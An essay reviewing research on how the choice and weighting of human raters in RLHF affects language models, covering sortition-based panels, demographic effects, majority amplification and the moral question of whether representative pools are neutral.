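Most preference datasets do not record who made each judgment, so few researchers have been able to change the rater pool and compare the resulting models. Their experiments suggest that a different pool produces a somewhat different model, but demographics explain less of the difference than the headline results imply.

### A panel chosen by lottery

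The most direct test is *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026). The researchers tried to make the raters in PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings from around the world, resemble the US adult population. They took their method from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by sortition.

The researchers set quotas on seven attributes, including religion. Many panels of 145 raters could satisfy these quotas, so they used an algorithm called LEXIMIN to choose one by lottery. LEXIMIN assigns each possible panel a probability so that the smallest chance any rater has of being selected is as large as possible. It then maximizes the next smallest chance, and so on.

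Suppose a pool has two older raters and eight younger ones, and half of a four-person panel must be older. Both older raters will be on every panel. A poorly designed lottery could fill the other two seats with the same two younger raters each time, leaving the other six with no chance of being chosen. LEXIMIN gives each younger rater a 25% chance.

The researchers drew one panel from their lottery and trained a model only on its members' judgments. They also trained a model on all 1,394 raters, weighting each person's judgments by that person's chance of selection. The two approaches are closely related. In training, a developer adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it fits the raters' choices. Let L_i be the model's average loss on rater i's comparisons, π_i that rater's chance of selection, and k the size of the panel. A panel's loss is the average of its members'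 losses. Over many draws, rater i is on the panel a fraction π_i of the time, so:

expected panel loss = (1/k) × Σ π_i L_i

The chances of selection add up to k because every panel has k members. (In the example, 1 + 1 + 8 × 0.25 = 4.) The right-hand side is therefore the average loss of the whole pool with each rater weighted by π_i, which is what the weighted model learns from. If the loss is 0.4 for each older rater and 0.8 for each younger one, every panel in the example has an average loss of 0.6, and so does the weighted pool. The unweighted pool has an average loss of 0.72.

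The researchers used direct preference optimization to apply both approaches to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They trained two more models for comparison, one on the whole unweighted pool and one on a subset of raters that PRISM's creators had selected to represent the United States. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then wrote 40 questions about each of 75 principles that members of the American public had helped to write. For each question, it ranked the answers of all four models and the original Llama five times by how well they followed the principle.

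| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average uses of each comparison | Rivals beaten, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel drawn by lottery | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Whole pool, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Whole pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None | – | – | – | 1.49 |

The panel's model beat the unweighted whole-pool model 61.8 percent of the time, and the weighted model beat it 52.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 50.6 to 53.4). The ranking was the same, with smaller gaps, when the researchers repeated the test with Llama models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

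The researchers later tried a second dataset and concluded that the correction is "useful but dataset-dependent". Weighting did comparatively better there because limiting the data to a panel discarded much better ratings.

### Where the panel's advantage came from

The researchers take their results as evidence that representative raters move a model towards the values of a representative public. But the panel and the weighted pool are meant to match the same demographics, and their losses are equal on average, so demographics can't explain why the panel's model did so much better than the weighted one. The weighted model's 52.0 percent is a better guide to the effect of the demographic correction, since that model and the unweighted one learned from the same data. A small gain is also to be expected if demographics explain only a few percent of the variation in ratings.

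The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's US sample, and 27 came from its British one. The researchers allowed this because they would otherwise have had too few people to choose from. Yet the panel's model beat the one trained on PRISM's US subset 57.6 percent of the time, on principles written by Americans. If the panel had succeeded by resembling the American public, the model trained on the US subset should have done at least as well, since its 230 people came from a sample designed to represent that public.

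The panel's closer match to the country on attributes such as religion is a good defense only if a Briton of the right age and religion is a good substitute for an American, which the study did not test. The researchers suggest that LEXIMIN includes more people with rare combinations of traits and depends less on the quirks of particular raters. But the lottery has these advantages over many draws, and a model trained on a single panel still learns the quirks of its 145 members.

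The amount of data is another possible explanation. The researchers trained every model for the same number of steps, so those with less data went over it more often. In the table, the trained models rank in order of how many times they trained on each comparison. The models also started from a version of Llama that could only continue text, so they had to learn to answer questions, and repetition may have helped with that. To test this explanation, the researchers retrained the two models with the least data for fewer steps, until their parameters had changed about as much as those of the other models. The order stayed the same. But I estimate from the length of those shorter runs that the panel's model still trained on each comparison about 12 times and the US subset's model about 7 times, compared with 2 for the whole pool's model.

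The result also depends on a single quota panel. The 95 percent confidence interval for the panel's 61.8 percent (60.2 to 63.4) accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of panel. None of the five models was trained on 145 raters picked at random without quotas, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the quotas from the effect of using a small group. Kirk and colleagues had already found that PRISM's model rankings varied considerably between random samples of 100 people. Training on several quota panels and several random panels of the same size would show how much the quotas matter.

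Even the comparison between the weighted and unweighted models involves two changes. The researchers gave each person on the panel and in the weighted pool the same base weight, however many comparisons they made. They do not describe doing this for the unweighted pool, where people who made more comparisons would then have more influence. Some of the weighted model's small advantage may therefore come from equalizing the base weights rather than from the demographic weights.

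Using GPT-5.2 as the judge adds further uncertainty. Its five rankings of each set of answers mostly agreed, but the researchers did not ask Americans whether they agreed with it. The longer of two answers won 53.7 percent of the time, a larger advantage than the weighted model's, so a slight difference in length could account for some of the weighted model's advantage.

### Models trained on separate groups

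Researchers can look for a stronger effect by training on one group at a time. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender, scoring qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness from 1 to 5. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so some were offensive.

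The researchers then trained separate versions of seven models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each pair. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the models' outputs. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between White and Black participants' models was 0.046. Ali and colleagues describe these effects as about 3 to 5 percentage points.

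The evidence here that raters' backgrounds affect a model is better than the sortition study's, because the groups supplied equal amounts of data and all three differences were statistically significant across the seven models. The toxicity result also matches the ratings, in which women judged the answers more toxic than men did. The results on emotional awareness are harder to interpret. Conservative and Black participants had seen more emotional awareness in the original answers than liberal and White participants had. If GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness more as White liberals do, it would give higher scores to models trained on White liberals' ratings. Its scores agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time, but that does not establish that Black or conservative users would agree with them.

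Agreement about toxicity within each group was only between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A model trained on women's ratings therefore learned from many women who disagreed with one another.

Ali and colleagues also varied how they collected and combined the ratings, so readers can compare the effect of the raters with that of the method. All the differences below are in toxicity.

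| Choice | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of two-point | 0.044 |
| All ratings instead of the majority's | 0.084 |
| Direct preference optimization instead of a rival training method | 0.139 |
| All ratings instead of only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

Replacing an all-male pool with an all-female one had less effect than any of the technical choices. A realistic correction to the pool would have a much smaller effect. If the effect is proportional to the group's share of the pool, moving from 60 percent men to 50 percent would change toxicity by about 0.0035. Men and women might also differ less on topics other than gender.

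The comparison is not entirely fair to demographics, because some of the technical choices also changed the amount of data. Raters disagreed on 85 percent of the answers, so keeping only unanimous ratings discards most of the dataset. But averaging each answer's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping every rating separately (0.242), while taking the majority's rating reduced it by only 0.158. Averaging and majority voting both leave one rating per answer, so the smaller reduction under majority voting probably has more to do with ignoring the people who disagreed than with having less data.

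### Traits in neutral conversations

Ali and colleagues trained models on ratings of the same qualities they later measured. It would be more worrying if a model could pick up a group's opinions from ratings unrelated to them. A pool of young graduates rating recipes and travel plans could then influence a model's answers about assisted dying.

A model can pick up another model's preferences by training on its text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model with a hidden liking for an animal paraphrased ordinary text, and a second model was trained on the paraphrases. When the animal was a dolphin, the second model's preference for it rose by about 19 percentage points, and by almost as much when the text contradicted the preference. However, most evidence for this kind of transfer comes from models that are copies of the same original. Human raters are not copies of the model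 they train, and they usually choose between answers instead of writing them.

Researchers at Stanford looked for such a transfer from human raters. They used PRISM conversations in which participants could talk about anything and were not asked to discuss values or controversies. They took about 600 comparisons per country from raters in the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico, trained a separate small model on each country's comparisons, and gave all four models the questions in GlobalOpinionQA. The models did not reliably match their own country's opinions better than other countries'. The American and British models seemed to match their own country's slightly better and the Chilean and Mexican models slightly worse, but all four differences were within the range of chance. All four models were closest to American and British opinion.

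The researchers also compared the writing style of the American and British models. Three of 22 features differed reliably, with the American model using more colons and the British one more question marks. A statistical test for telling the two models apart by style was right 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

These results don't support the idea that raters pass on unrelated opinions, but they can't rule it out. The models had only half a billion parameters, and 600 comparisons may be too few to change opinions a model has already picked up from its training text. A company that trains on hundreds of thousands of comparisons could see an effect this experiment was too small to detect.

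### How training can erase a minority

A model may not match the public even if its rater pool does so perfectly. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that training strongly magnifies majority preferences at the settings developers use. Developers typically set β, the strength of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, between 0.01 and 0.1. Suppose that 80 percent of both the public and the raters prefer a neutral answer on assisted dying, while 20 percent prefer one that takes a side. If the two answers were equally likely before this training and β is 0.1, the four-to-one majority becomes 4^10 to one, and the minority's answer appears about once in a million responses.

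This limits what a correction to the pool can achieve. Suppose the minority had made up 10 percent of the original pool instead of 20. The resulting model would have given their answer about once in 3.5 billion responses. Correcting the pool would double the minority's share of the raters, but users wouldn't notice any change. The correction matters far more when opinion is almost evenly divided, as it was among the graduates and non-graduates in the earlier example.

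*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that a single reward model cannot represent a population with diverse preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) identifies the starting model as another source of bias. If the starting model almost never gives a certain answer, training may not make that answer common even when raters prefer it. For example, with β (the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model) set to 1, an answer given 1 percent of the time before training would rise to only about 4 percent if 80 percent of raters preferred it. A lower β would give raters' preferences more influence, but it would also amplify the majority's preference.

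Slocum and colleagues propose separating these two effects, with one setting for how closely the model stays to its starting point and another for how varied its answers are. At one value of the second setting, an 80/20 split among raters stays roughly 80/20 in the model's answers. They got the best results between this proportional setting and standard training. Some disagreement among raters is error, which favouring the majority helps to filter out, and they note that much of the disagreement in Anthropic's early dataset may be noise. But favouring the majority also removes considered minority views, because the training method cannot distinguish them from careless mistakes.

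A model that gives each answer at random in proportion to its support can satisfy fewer users than one that always sides with the majority. Suppose 80 percent of users prefer one answer and 20 percent prefer another. The proportional model gives users in the majority their preferred answer 80 percent of the time and users in the minority theirs 20 percent of the time. Overall, 68 percent of users get the answer they prefer, compared with 80 percent if the model always sides with the majority. The model's output as a whole represents the minority, but most members of that minority still get an answer they like less.

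Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer an answer. Suppose 60 percent of people slightly prefer answer A, valuing it at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the other 40 percent value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone always picks the answer they like better, A wins, even though its average value is 0.36, compared with 0.70 for B. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves that no training method can avoid this kind of loss in average value in every population when each rater makes only one comparison. RLHF can do much worse than the best available method, because it fits one reward model to a "mythical user" who represents everyone.

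Oko, Ulichney and colleagues are more optimistic in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which shares an author, Nika Haghtalab, with the earlier paper. They find that RLHF comes close to the best possible average when raters compare the kinds of answers the model already tends to give. When they compare other kinds of answers, the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. So diverse preferences do not usually make RLHF fail on average, but it can still serve a particular group badly.

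Two simulations suggest that balanced sampling does not guarantee equal treatment. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, created three equal groups of 20 simulated raters, one preferring concise answers, one detailed and one technical. A single reward model trained on all of them predicted one group's choices 56 percent of the time and the other two groups' about 41 percent. Separate reward models for each style of preference did better for every group. But the shared model was right less than half the time overall, which is worse than guessing, so it may have been a poor model. Berber and Oğuztüzün's *Who Benefits from Alignment?* simulated a pool of 5,000 Americans that matched census figures on traits such as age and education, yet the more educated among them benefited more from training. The difference was tiny, and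 the study used versions of the same Llama model both to train on the preferences and to judge the results.

Several proposals try to preserve disagreement after sampling. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* describes a way to estimate how many people hold each set of preferences and make the model's behaviour proportional to those numbers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models whose disagreements reflect those among raters, without needing demographic data. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diversity can lose it if they end by choosing a single acceptable answer.

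A model could also give different answers to different users. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, imagine two equally common kinds of user who each value only one of two answers. Any fixed mixture of the answers gives users, on average, half the satisfaction they could have, while a model with information about who is asking can satisfy everyone. They tested a group-based method of this kind on people's ratings of four coffees. With a standard method that treated everyone alike, the best fixed mixture for the worst-served group would have given its members 28 percent more satisfaction than they got. With the group-based method, the figure was 8 percent.

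For a model of this kind, the number of raters from a group matters more than the group's share of the pool. Brodkey and colleagues show that the possible error for a group shrinks as more of its members take part, so small groups get the least reliable answers in a proportional pool. A developer who wanted to serve every group equally well would recruit more people from small groups than a proportional pool includes, and would have to decide in advance which groups to count.

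## Is representativeness neutral between rival values?

A company that wants its model to reflect more than its own staff's values needs a way to choose raters that does not bring those values back in. Demographic sampling looks suitable, because the company can pick people by age, sex or education without asking what they believe. A defender could set out the argument like this:

1. A developer who chooses raters for their moral views has to judge which views deserve a place in the pool, and so takes a side in the dispute that the raters are supposed to settle.
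2. A developer who matches a pool to the census chooses raters without looking at their moral views.
3. So a developer who matches a pool to the census takes no side in the dispute.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the further premise that a developer can favour a view only by selecting people because they hold it. That premise is false, because a developer could ignore her recruits' opinions and still exclude observant Jews by holding every rating session on a Saturday, when they cannot work.

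Whether that premise is true depends on what "neutral" means. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Gaus complains that most political philosophers know whether they are for or against neutrality but are confused about what it is. He notes that they regularly distinguish neutrality in the reasons for a policy from neutrality in its effects. A rater pool could be neutral in either of these ways, or only in how the developer selects people. Selection is neutral if the developer ignores what candidates think. The justification is neutral if people with rival moral views could all accept the reasons for selecting raters that way. The outcome is neutral if the resulting model favours no view.

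### Neutral selection and neutral outcomes

A random draw from the whole population is neutral in that nobody's opinions affect their chance of being selected. A random draw from the developer's staff, or from the bishops of one church, is neutral in the same way. A developer can pick members of a group without regard to their opinions and still have a good idea of what the group will say. So neutral selection isn't a reason to prefer a pool that matches the public to one that matches the staff.

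A similar problem arises when the developer decides which traits to match. Suppose that 40 percent of a country is religiously observant, and that 30 percent of observant people and 70 percent of everyone else approve of an answer in favour of legal assisted dying. Then 54 percent of the country approves. Suppose also that observant people make up 60 percent of the volunteers at every age and level of education. If the developer matches the pool on age and education only, 46 percent of it will approve, but adding a quota for religious observance will raise that to 54 percent. Although she never looks at raters' opinions of assisted dying, anyone who knows how religion and opinion are related can tell which list of traits will produce a majority in favour.

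On many questions no outcome is neutral, because a model either produces a disputed output or doesn't, and somebody loses either way. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that in a country where most people reject same-sex relationships, a model must either accommodate the majority or override it, so no neutral option exists "at the level of substance". Many people would accept a balanced answer on assisted dying, but someone who thinks it is plainly wrong may object to a model that treats the matter as open.

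Counting every rater equally can still produce labels that match some groups' judgments better than others'. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared individual annotators' labels with everyone's combined labels. Agreement averaged 0.42 among White annotators and 0.37 among Black annotators. The difference was statistically significant, but the typical spread within each group was about five times as large.

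*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) shows that averaging can even give a minority less than its proportionate influence. Suppose 80 percent of raters care only about users' freedom and 20 percent care only about avoiding offence. A developer averages their priorities, so the model gives freedom a weight of 0.8 and avoiding offence a weight of 0.2. When one answer is better for freedom and the other is less offensive, the two groups disagree, and the model sides with the minority only if the difference in offence is more than four times the difference in freedom. If the cases are plotted by the size of these two differences and spread evenly in all directions from the origin, this condition covers about 14 of the 90 degrees in which the groups disagree. The minority then gets its way in about 16 percent of disagreements instead of 20 percent, and it would do so even less often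 if the groups' priorities were directly opposed.

Defenders of representative pools can concede that the results favor some values over others without weakening their case much. Elections have losers too, and a procedure that gave the same result whatever people thought would be useless for consulting them. But defenders do have to claim that people on all sides could accept the reasons for using such a pool.

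A rule can treat rival views evenly without having a neutral justification. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* discusses the philosopher Charles Larmore's influential reading of John Stuart Mill. According to Larmore, Mill's principles for when the law may interfere with people do not favour any way of life, but Mill defended them by appealing to the value of individuality, which many reasonable people do not share. A census-matched pool may likewise be selected even-handedly but justified by a contested value.

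### What a developer must settle before consulting anyone

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum argues that designers who want an AI system to follow society's values must first decide whose values count (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). They can't leave these decisions to the public, because there is no single public view to consult until the decisions have been made.

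Standing covers both the boundary problem of which population to sample and the question of whom to include within that population. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and rater pools normally leave them out. Baum points out that this can bias the result, since young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people. Future generations cannot take part, though they may live with the consequences. Some developers would also want to exclude people with vicious or deranged views, but ideas of madness have changed a great deal over time, and today's could be wrong too.

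Values are hard to measure because one person can hold several views on the same question. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from a questionnaire would save energy, and either could be said to follow her true values. Researchers face the same problem when they measure how much less people value future gains and losses than present ones. Across 41 studies, estimates of the annual discount rate ranged from minus 6 percent, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it doesn't matter at all. Some of this range comes from differences in what people were valuing, but Baum attributes much of it to the method. A designer could choose the method that gives the better result, but judging which result is better requires the kind of moral opinion she was hoping to get from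 the public.

The wording of a rating task can change the result even when the raters and their views stay the same. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three raters who agree that a model should give an answer only if it is both safe and helpful. The first finds one answer safe but unhelpful, the second finds it helpful but unsafe, and the third finds it both safe and helpful. If the developer asks whether the model should give the answer, two of the three say no. If she asks about safety and helpfulness separately, a majority says yes to each, so she concludes that the model should give it.

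Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the problem of aggregation with 23 people who rank three options. The options could be the two earlier answers on assisted dying, A (which presents both sides) and B (which supports legalisation), and a third, C, which declines to discuss the subject.

| Number of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
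| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the Borda count, an option gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and transfers its six votes to those raters' second choices. A then beats B by 12 to 11. The method of ranked pairs compares two options at a time. Here A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which forms a cycle. The method resolves it by ignoring the narrowest result, A's 12–11 win over B, so B wins. All three methods count every rater equally, but each picks a different winner. Conitzer and colleagues note that some standard forms of RLHF implicitly use the Borda count, so a developer may have chosen a voting rule without ever thinking about it.

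Seth Baum weighs three possible reasons for following society's values. Designers might hope to avoid making ethical decisions themselves, but they still have to make the three above. They might expect a large crowd to reach better moral conclusions, but to check this they would need a standard of "better" that didn't come from the crowd. Or they might think that people deserve a say in what affects them. Baum finds this last reason admirable but weak, because consulting the public can reduce but not eliminate how far designers impose their own views. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) similarly argue that combining people's views only moves the moral commitments elsewhere, often where nobody can see them.

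These arguments show that a developer can't avoid moral decisions, but not that she takes a side on assisted dying each time she makes one. A developer who picks a voting rule before collecting any ratings may have no idea which side it will help, and two people who disagree about assisted dying could easily agree on the rule. Her decisions about standing are harder to defend this way, because she can often predict their effects.

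### Equal weight as a moral principle

A proportional pool normally gives each rater's judgment equal weight. This may express a moral view, even though it can seem not to. Gabriel notes that one person, one vote can be understood as an expression of the value of equality. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutrality, Political* concludes more generally that a principle of neutrality based on equality or autonomy cannot be neutral about all values.

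People could reject equal weight for several reasons. A believer may think that a religious authority understands the moral law better than a random sample of the public does. Someone else may want more weight for people with good moral judgment, or for those whom a decision affects most. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, think that some of the people affected may reasonably reject the assumptions behind any recognisably democratic procedure, such as the assumption that votes should be free and equal. Replacing votes with discussion doesn't avoid the problem, because discussion also requires commitments. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which favours discussion, lists equal voice and mutual respect among them.

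The usual requirement in social choice theory is anonymity, which means that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. This rules out giving anyone's vote extra weight. Conitzer and colleagues don't assume that AI developers should adopt anonymity, and leave open whether the norms of democratic voting apply to AI at all. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several alternatives, such as requiring consensus or doing as well as possible for the worst-off group, and treats each as a different moral priority.

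The choice of weights can reverse a verdict. Suppose a panel of 100 people matches the public and judges whether a model may use a certain slur in jokes. Five belong to the group the slur targets, and all five object. Among the other 95 people, 57 (60 percent) find the jokes acceptable. With equal votes, 57 percent of the panel approves, and the model may use the slur. If the developer gives the targeted group half of the total weight, approval falls to 30 percent (half of 0 percent plus half of 60 percent), and the model may not use it.

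Giving five people half the weight is drastic, since each then counts as much as 19 of the others, but a much smaller adjustment would also change the verdict. If each member of the targeted group counts x times, the approval rate is 57 / (95 + 5x), which falls below one half once x is greater than 3.8.

OpenAI researchers wrote in the InstructGPT paper that when a model produces text that disproportionately affects a minority group, developers may want to give more weight to raters from that group. *Jury Learning* (2022) proposes a system that lets a developer decide whose judgments a model should follow, and gives the example of relying more on LGBTQ+ annotators when a comment concerns LGBTQ+ issues. One reason it gives is that these annotators may know more about transphobic comments than the general public does. This reason treats their ratings as better evidence, so it would support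 extra weight only where their knowledge makes a difference.

The other reason to give the group extra weight is that it has more at stake. The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* applies the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. On this theory, equal votes are unfair to the five panel members if the slur matters more to each of them than to each of the others. Weighting votes in proportion to the strength of the claims would change the panel's verdict if the slur mattered more than 3.8 times as much to each of the five as to each of the others.

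But weighting by stakes isn't neutral either, because people disagree about what counts as a stake, and a developer has to decide who is right in order to set the weights. On assisted dying, terminally ill patients, disabled people who fear pressure to end their lives, and doctors who would have to carry out the law could all claim to be the most affected. On blasphemy, a devout person might say that it hurts believers as deeply as a slur hurts its targets, while a secular person might reply that offending a doctrine doesn't injure anyone.

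### Asking the panel to approve itself

A company might try to settle whether representative panels should decide an AI model's values by asking such a panel. Suppose 80 of 100 members say yes. The other 20, who would rather the model follow religious teaching, have no new reason to agree, because the vote has authority for them only if they already accept that the panel should decide. Similarly, if a council of clerics voted that clerics should decide, the company would not treat the vote as proof.

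Steingrüber and Baum call this the "bootstrapping problem". A democratic procedure is supposed to justify a model's rules, but they argue that it can't justify anything else if nobody has justified the procedure. An earlier vote on the procedure would need its own justification, and so would a vote on the pool's boundaries. Baum notes that in the United States and other countries, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Nobody could have made that decision if it had required a fully inclusive electorate.

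That change was right because there were good reasons for it, even though an unrepresentative electorate made it. A company could also defend a representative panel on its merits, but its defence would then rest on a moral principle, such as that everyone deserves an equal say, rather than on the panel's approval.

Asking the panel can still be informative. If the panel voted against its own authority, for example by saying that doctors should judge medical answers, the company would be in an awkward position, because to follow the vote it would have to stop following the panel. If the panel voted in favour, and most of its religious members and most of those who trust experts voted yes, the company would have some evidence that people with rival views can accept the arrangement. But it would be using the panel as a poll, and people sometimes accept arrangements that are unfair to them.

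### Prejudiced and manipulated opinion

Even a perfect sample of the public reproduces its prejudices. Kazeev and Phan give this as a reason not to align AI with people's preferences at all. They cite a UNICEF estimate that roughly 30 percent of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and surveys in which majorities across much of the Middle East, Africa and parts of Eurasia reject homosexuality. They estimate that well over two billion adults live in countries with such majorities.

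Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Thirty percent is a minority, so a globally representative pool would presumably reject the view that children need hitting, though pools in some countries would not. The two billion adults seem to include everyone in the countries concerned, whatever they believe. Kazeev and Phan also cite a survey in which 68 percent of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services, but a person can believe this and still detest bribery. Still, one case in which most members of a representative pool favour something unjust is enough for the argument, and history has many. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because earlier generations accepted serious injustices and this one may be doing so too.

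Kazeev and Phan think developers should aim for competence within limits set by accuracy, honesty and respect for law, and allow variation between groups only once these standards are met. They consider the objection that the standards are themselves Western, and concede that any defence of them comes from within some tradition. But they reply that each standard is judged against something other than opinion, as accuracy is judged against reality.

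It isn't clear, however, that the floor can do all Kazeev and Phan want. They count more than 130 jurisdictions where hitting children at home is lawful. An accurate model could report that hitting children harms their development, but concluding that parents should not do it takes a moral judgment. The floor also doesn't settle the case of the slur, because a joke can be offensive without being false or illegal. Kazeev and Phan accept that many real trade-offs between values lie above the floor, and for those a developer still has to decide whose judgment to follow.

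A defender of representative pools has to make a similar inference, from what most people value to what a model ought to do, and better sampling can't justify it. *Justice After Identity* (2026) says that a system trained to win raters' approval is aligned with that procedure, "not necessarily with justice".

Public opinion may also be the product of manipulation. Seth Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) surveys ways to change the values that an AI system learns from society. Designers could count only their allies as members of society, ask loaded questions or group people to their own advantage, as politicians do when they gerrymander. Outsiders could change society itself. In Baum's most extreme example, someone kills everyone who disagrees with them, and a system that follows the values of the living then adopts the killer's values. Indigenous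 peoples' values already count for less in any proportional sample because of past genocides.

Demographic matching does not protect against manipulation of public opinion. Suppose a campaign raises support for assisted dying from 45 to 55 percent. An accurate sample will show the change whether the campaign published real hospital records or invented ones. Baum defines manipulation broadly enough to include education and moral argument, which can change people's values, often for the better. To separate good influence from bad, a developer needs a standard that doesn't come from public opinion, because the developer will use it to decide which opinions to trust.

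Raters can also manipulate the result by misreporting their views. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two raters give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If she reports that honestly, the average is 5, but if she gives a 0, it falls to 4, which is closer to what she wants. The median would be 6 either way, so using it would remove her reason to exaggerate. Majorities can exploit averaging too. In the earlier example of freedom and offence, the 80 percent could pretend to want offensive answers a quarter as strongly as they want freedom. Their weight on offence would then cancel out the minority's, leaving freedom as the only value with any weight in the average.

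### The case for equal standing

Defenders of representative pools can concede all of this and still argue that equal standing is the best starting point. The principle is thin, since accepting it means believing only that nobody's claim to a say is worth more than anybody else's, not that all moral views are equally good or that majorities are usually right. Millions of religious people vote in elections on these terms. A devout person can likewise think her neighbours badly mistaken about assisted dying and still accept that they have as much right as she does to help decide what a shared system will say about it.

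People can also accept equal standing for different reasons. Gabriel draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on principles for a particular purpose without agreeing on why the principles are right. One person might support an equal say because they believe everyone is equal before God, another because it keeps the peace, and a third because rulers neglect people who have no vote. If enough people with rival outlooks could endorse equal standing, its justification would be neutral in the sense that matters, even though equal standing is a moral principle.

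The alternatives to representativeness usually require people to accept more. A developer who defers to religious authority has to pick a religion, and one who defers to moral experts has to say what makes someone an expert. If a company's staff write the rules, then in Baum's terms only the staff have standing. The company can't avoid choosing, since its model will behave in some way regardless. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) observes that some decisions, such as the content of a model's constitution, cannot leave every disagreement open, and looks to democratic methods to make the result legitimate.

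Gabriel gives a further reason to prefer a fair procedure to the best available moral theory. Even a developer who had found the true morality could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, because reasonable people would go on disagreeing. If she built it into a powerful system anyway, she would be imposing it on them. Steingrüber and Baum describe a gap in justification when nobody can show that a model's rules are correct. Giving everyone affected a say is an attempt to justify the rules politically instead of theoretically. On this view, people need a fair procedure because they disagree deeply, so it is no objection that the procedure fails to find the right answer. They still have to agree on what makes it fair.

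These replies are strong against a company that would impose its staff's values or those of one religion. They are weaker against someone who wants extra weight for the people most affected. That person may also believe in equality, but take it to mean giving equal consideration to what each person stands to lose. Gabriel discusses Rawls's test of fairness, in which people choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be. Someone who applied the test to the panel of 100 would have a 5 percent chance of belonging to the group that the slur targets. If she wanted the best result on average, she would reject equal votes in this case once the slur mattered more than 3.8 times as much to its targets as to the others. If she were more cautious, she might want to protect the group even when the difference was smaller. So a procedure could be fair in Gabriel's sense without counting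 everyone's vote equally.

Equal standing suggests giving every person the same chance of a place. A plain lottery does this, but quotas can give people very different chances, so equal standing does not lead directly to demographic quotas. In the earlier example of a lottery with an age quota, both older raters were certain to be on the panel, while each younger one had a 25 percent chance. The best defence of quotas is that some people are more likely to volunteer than others, and quotas bring the pool closer to what a lottery among the whole public would have produced. How much closer depends on whether the developer has picked the traits that distinguish volunteers from everyone else.

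## What if representative raters are less competent?

A pool that matches the census gives careless raters the same weight as careful ones. People accept this in elections, and anyone who believes in an equal say may accept it here too. But raters also judge whether a model gives the right drug dose, and a wrong dose is dangerous however many people approved the answer. A developer might well get safer medical answers from 15 doctors than from 100 members of the public. It is less clear that the developer should also ask the doctors about the ethics of assisted dying.

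### What a rater can be good at

An answer on assisted dying might include the names of the drugs doctors use, a claim that legal safeguards protect disabled patients from pressure, and the conclusion that a dying person's wish to end their life deserves respect.

A pharmacologist is more likely than most people to spot a mistake about the drugs, and a reference book can show who is right. Whether the safeguards work is also partly a factual question, but a disabled person who has felt pressure from relatives or hospital staff may be better able to answer it than a pharmacologist.

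The conclusion about respect is a moral judgment, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone is an expert on moral questions. The argument for moral expertise is that some people have studied the arguments for longer than others, know more of the relevant facts and contradict themselves less. The objection is that there is no agreed way to check their conclusions. We can judge doctors by whether their patients recover, but a bishop and a secular ethicist would set different ethics exams and pass different candidates. Even if moral experts exist, a developer would have to identify them by a test that people with opposing moral views could accept.

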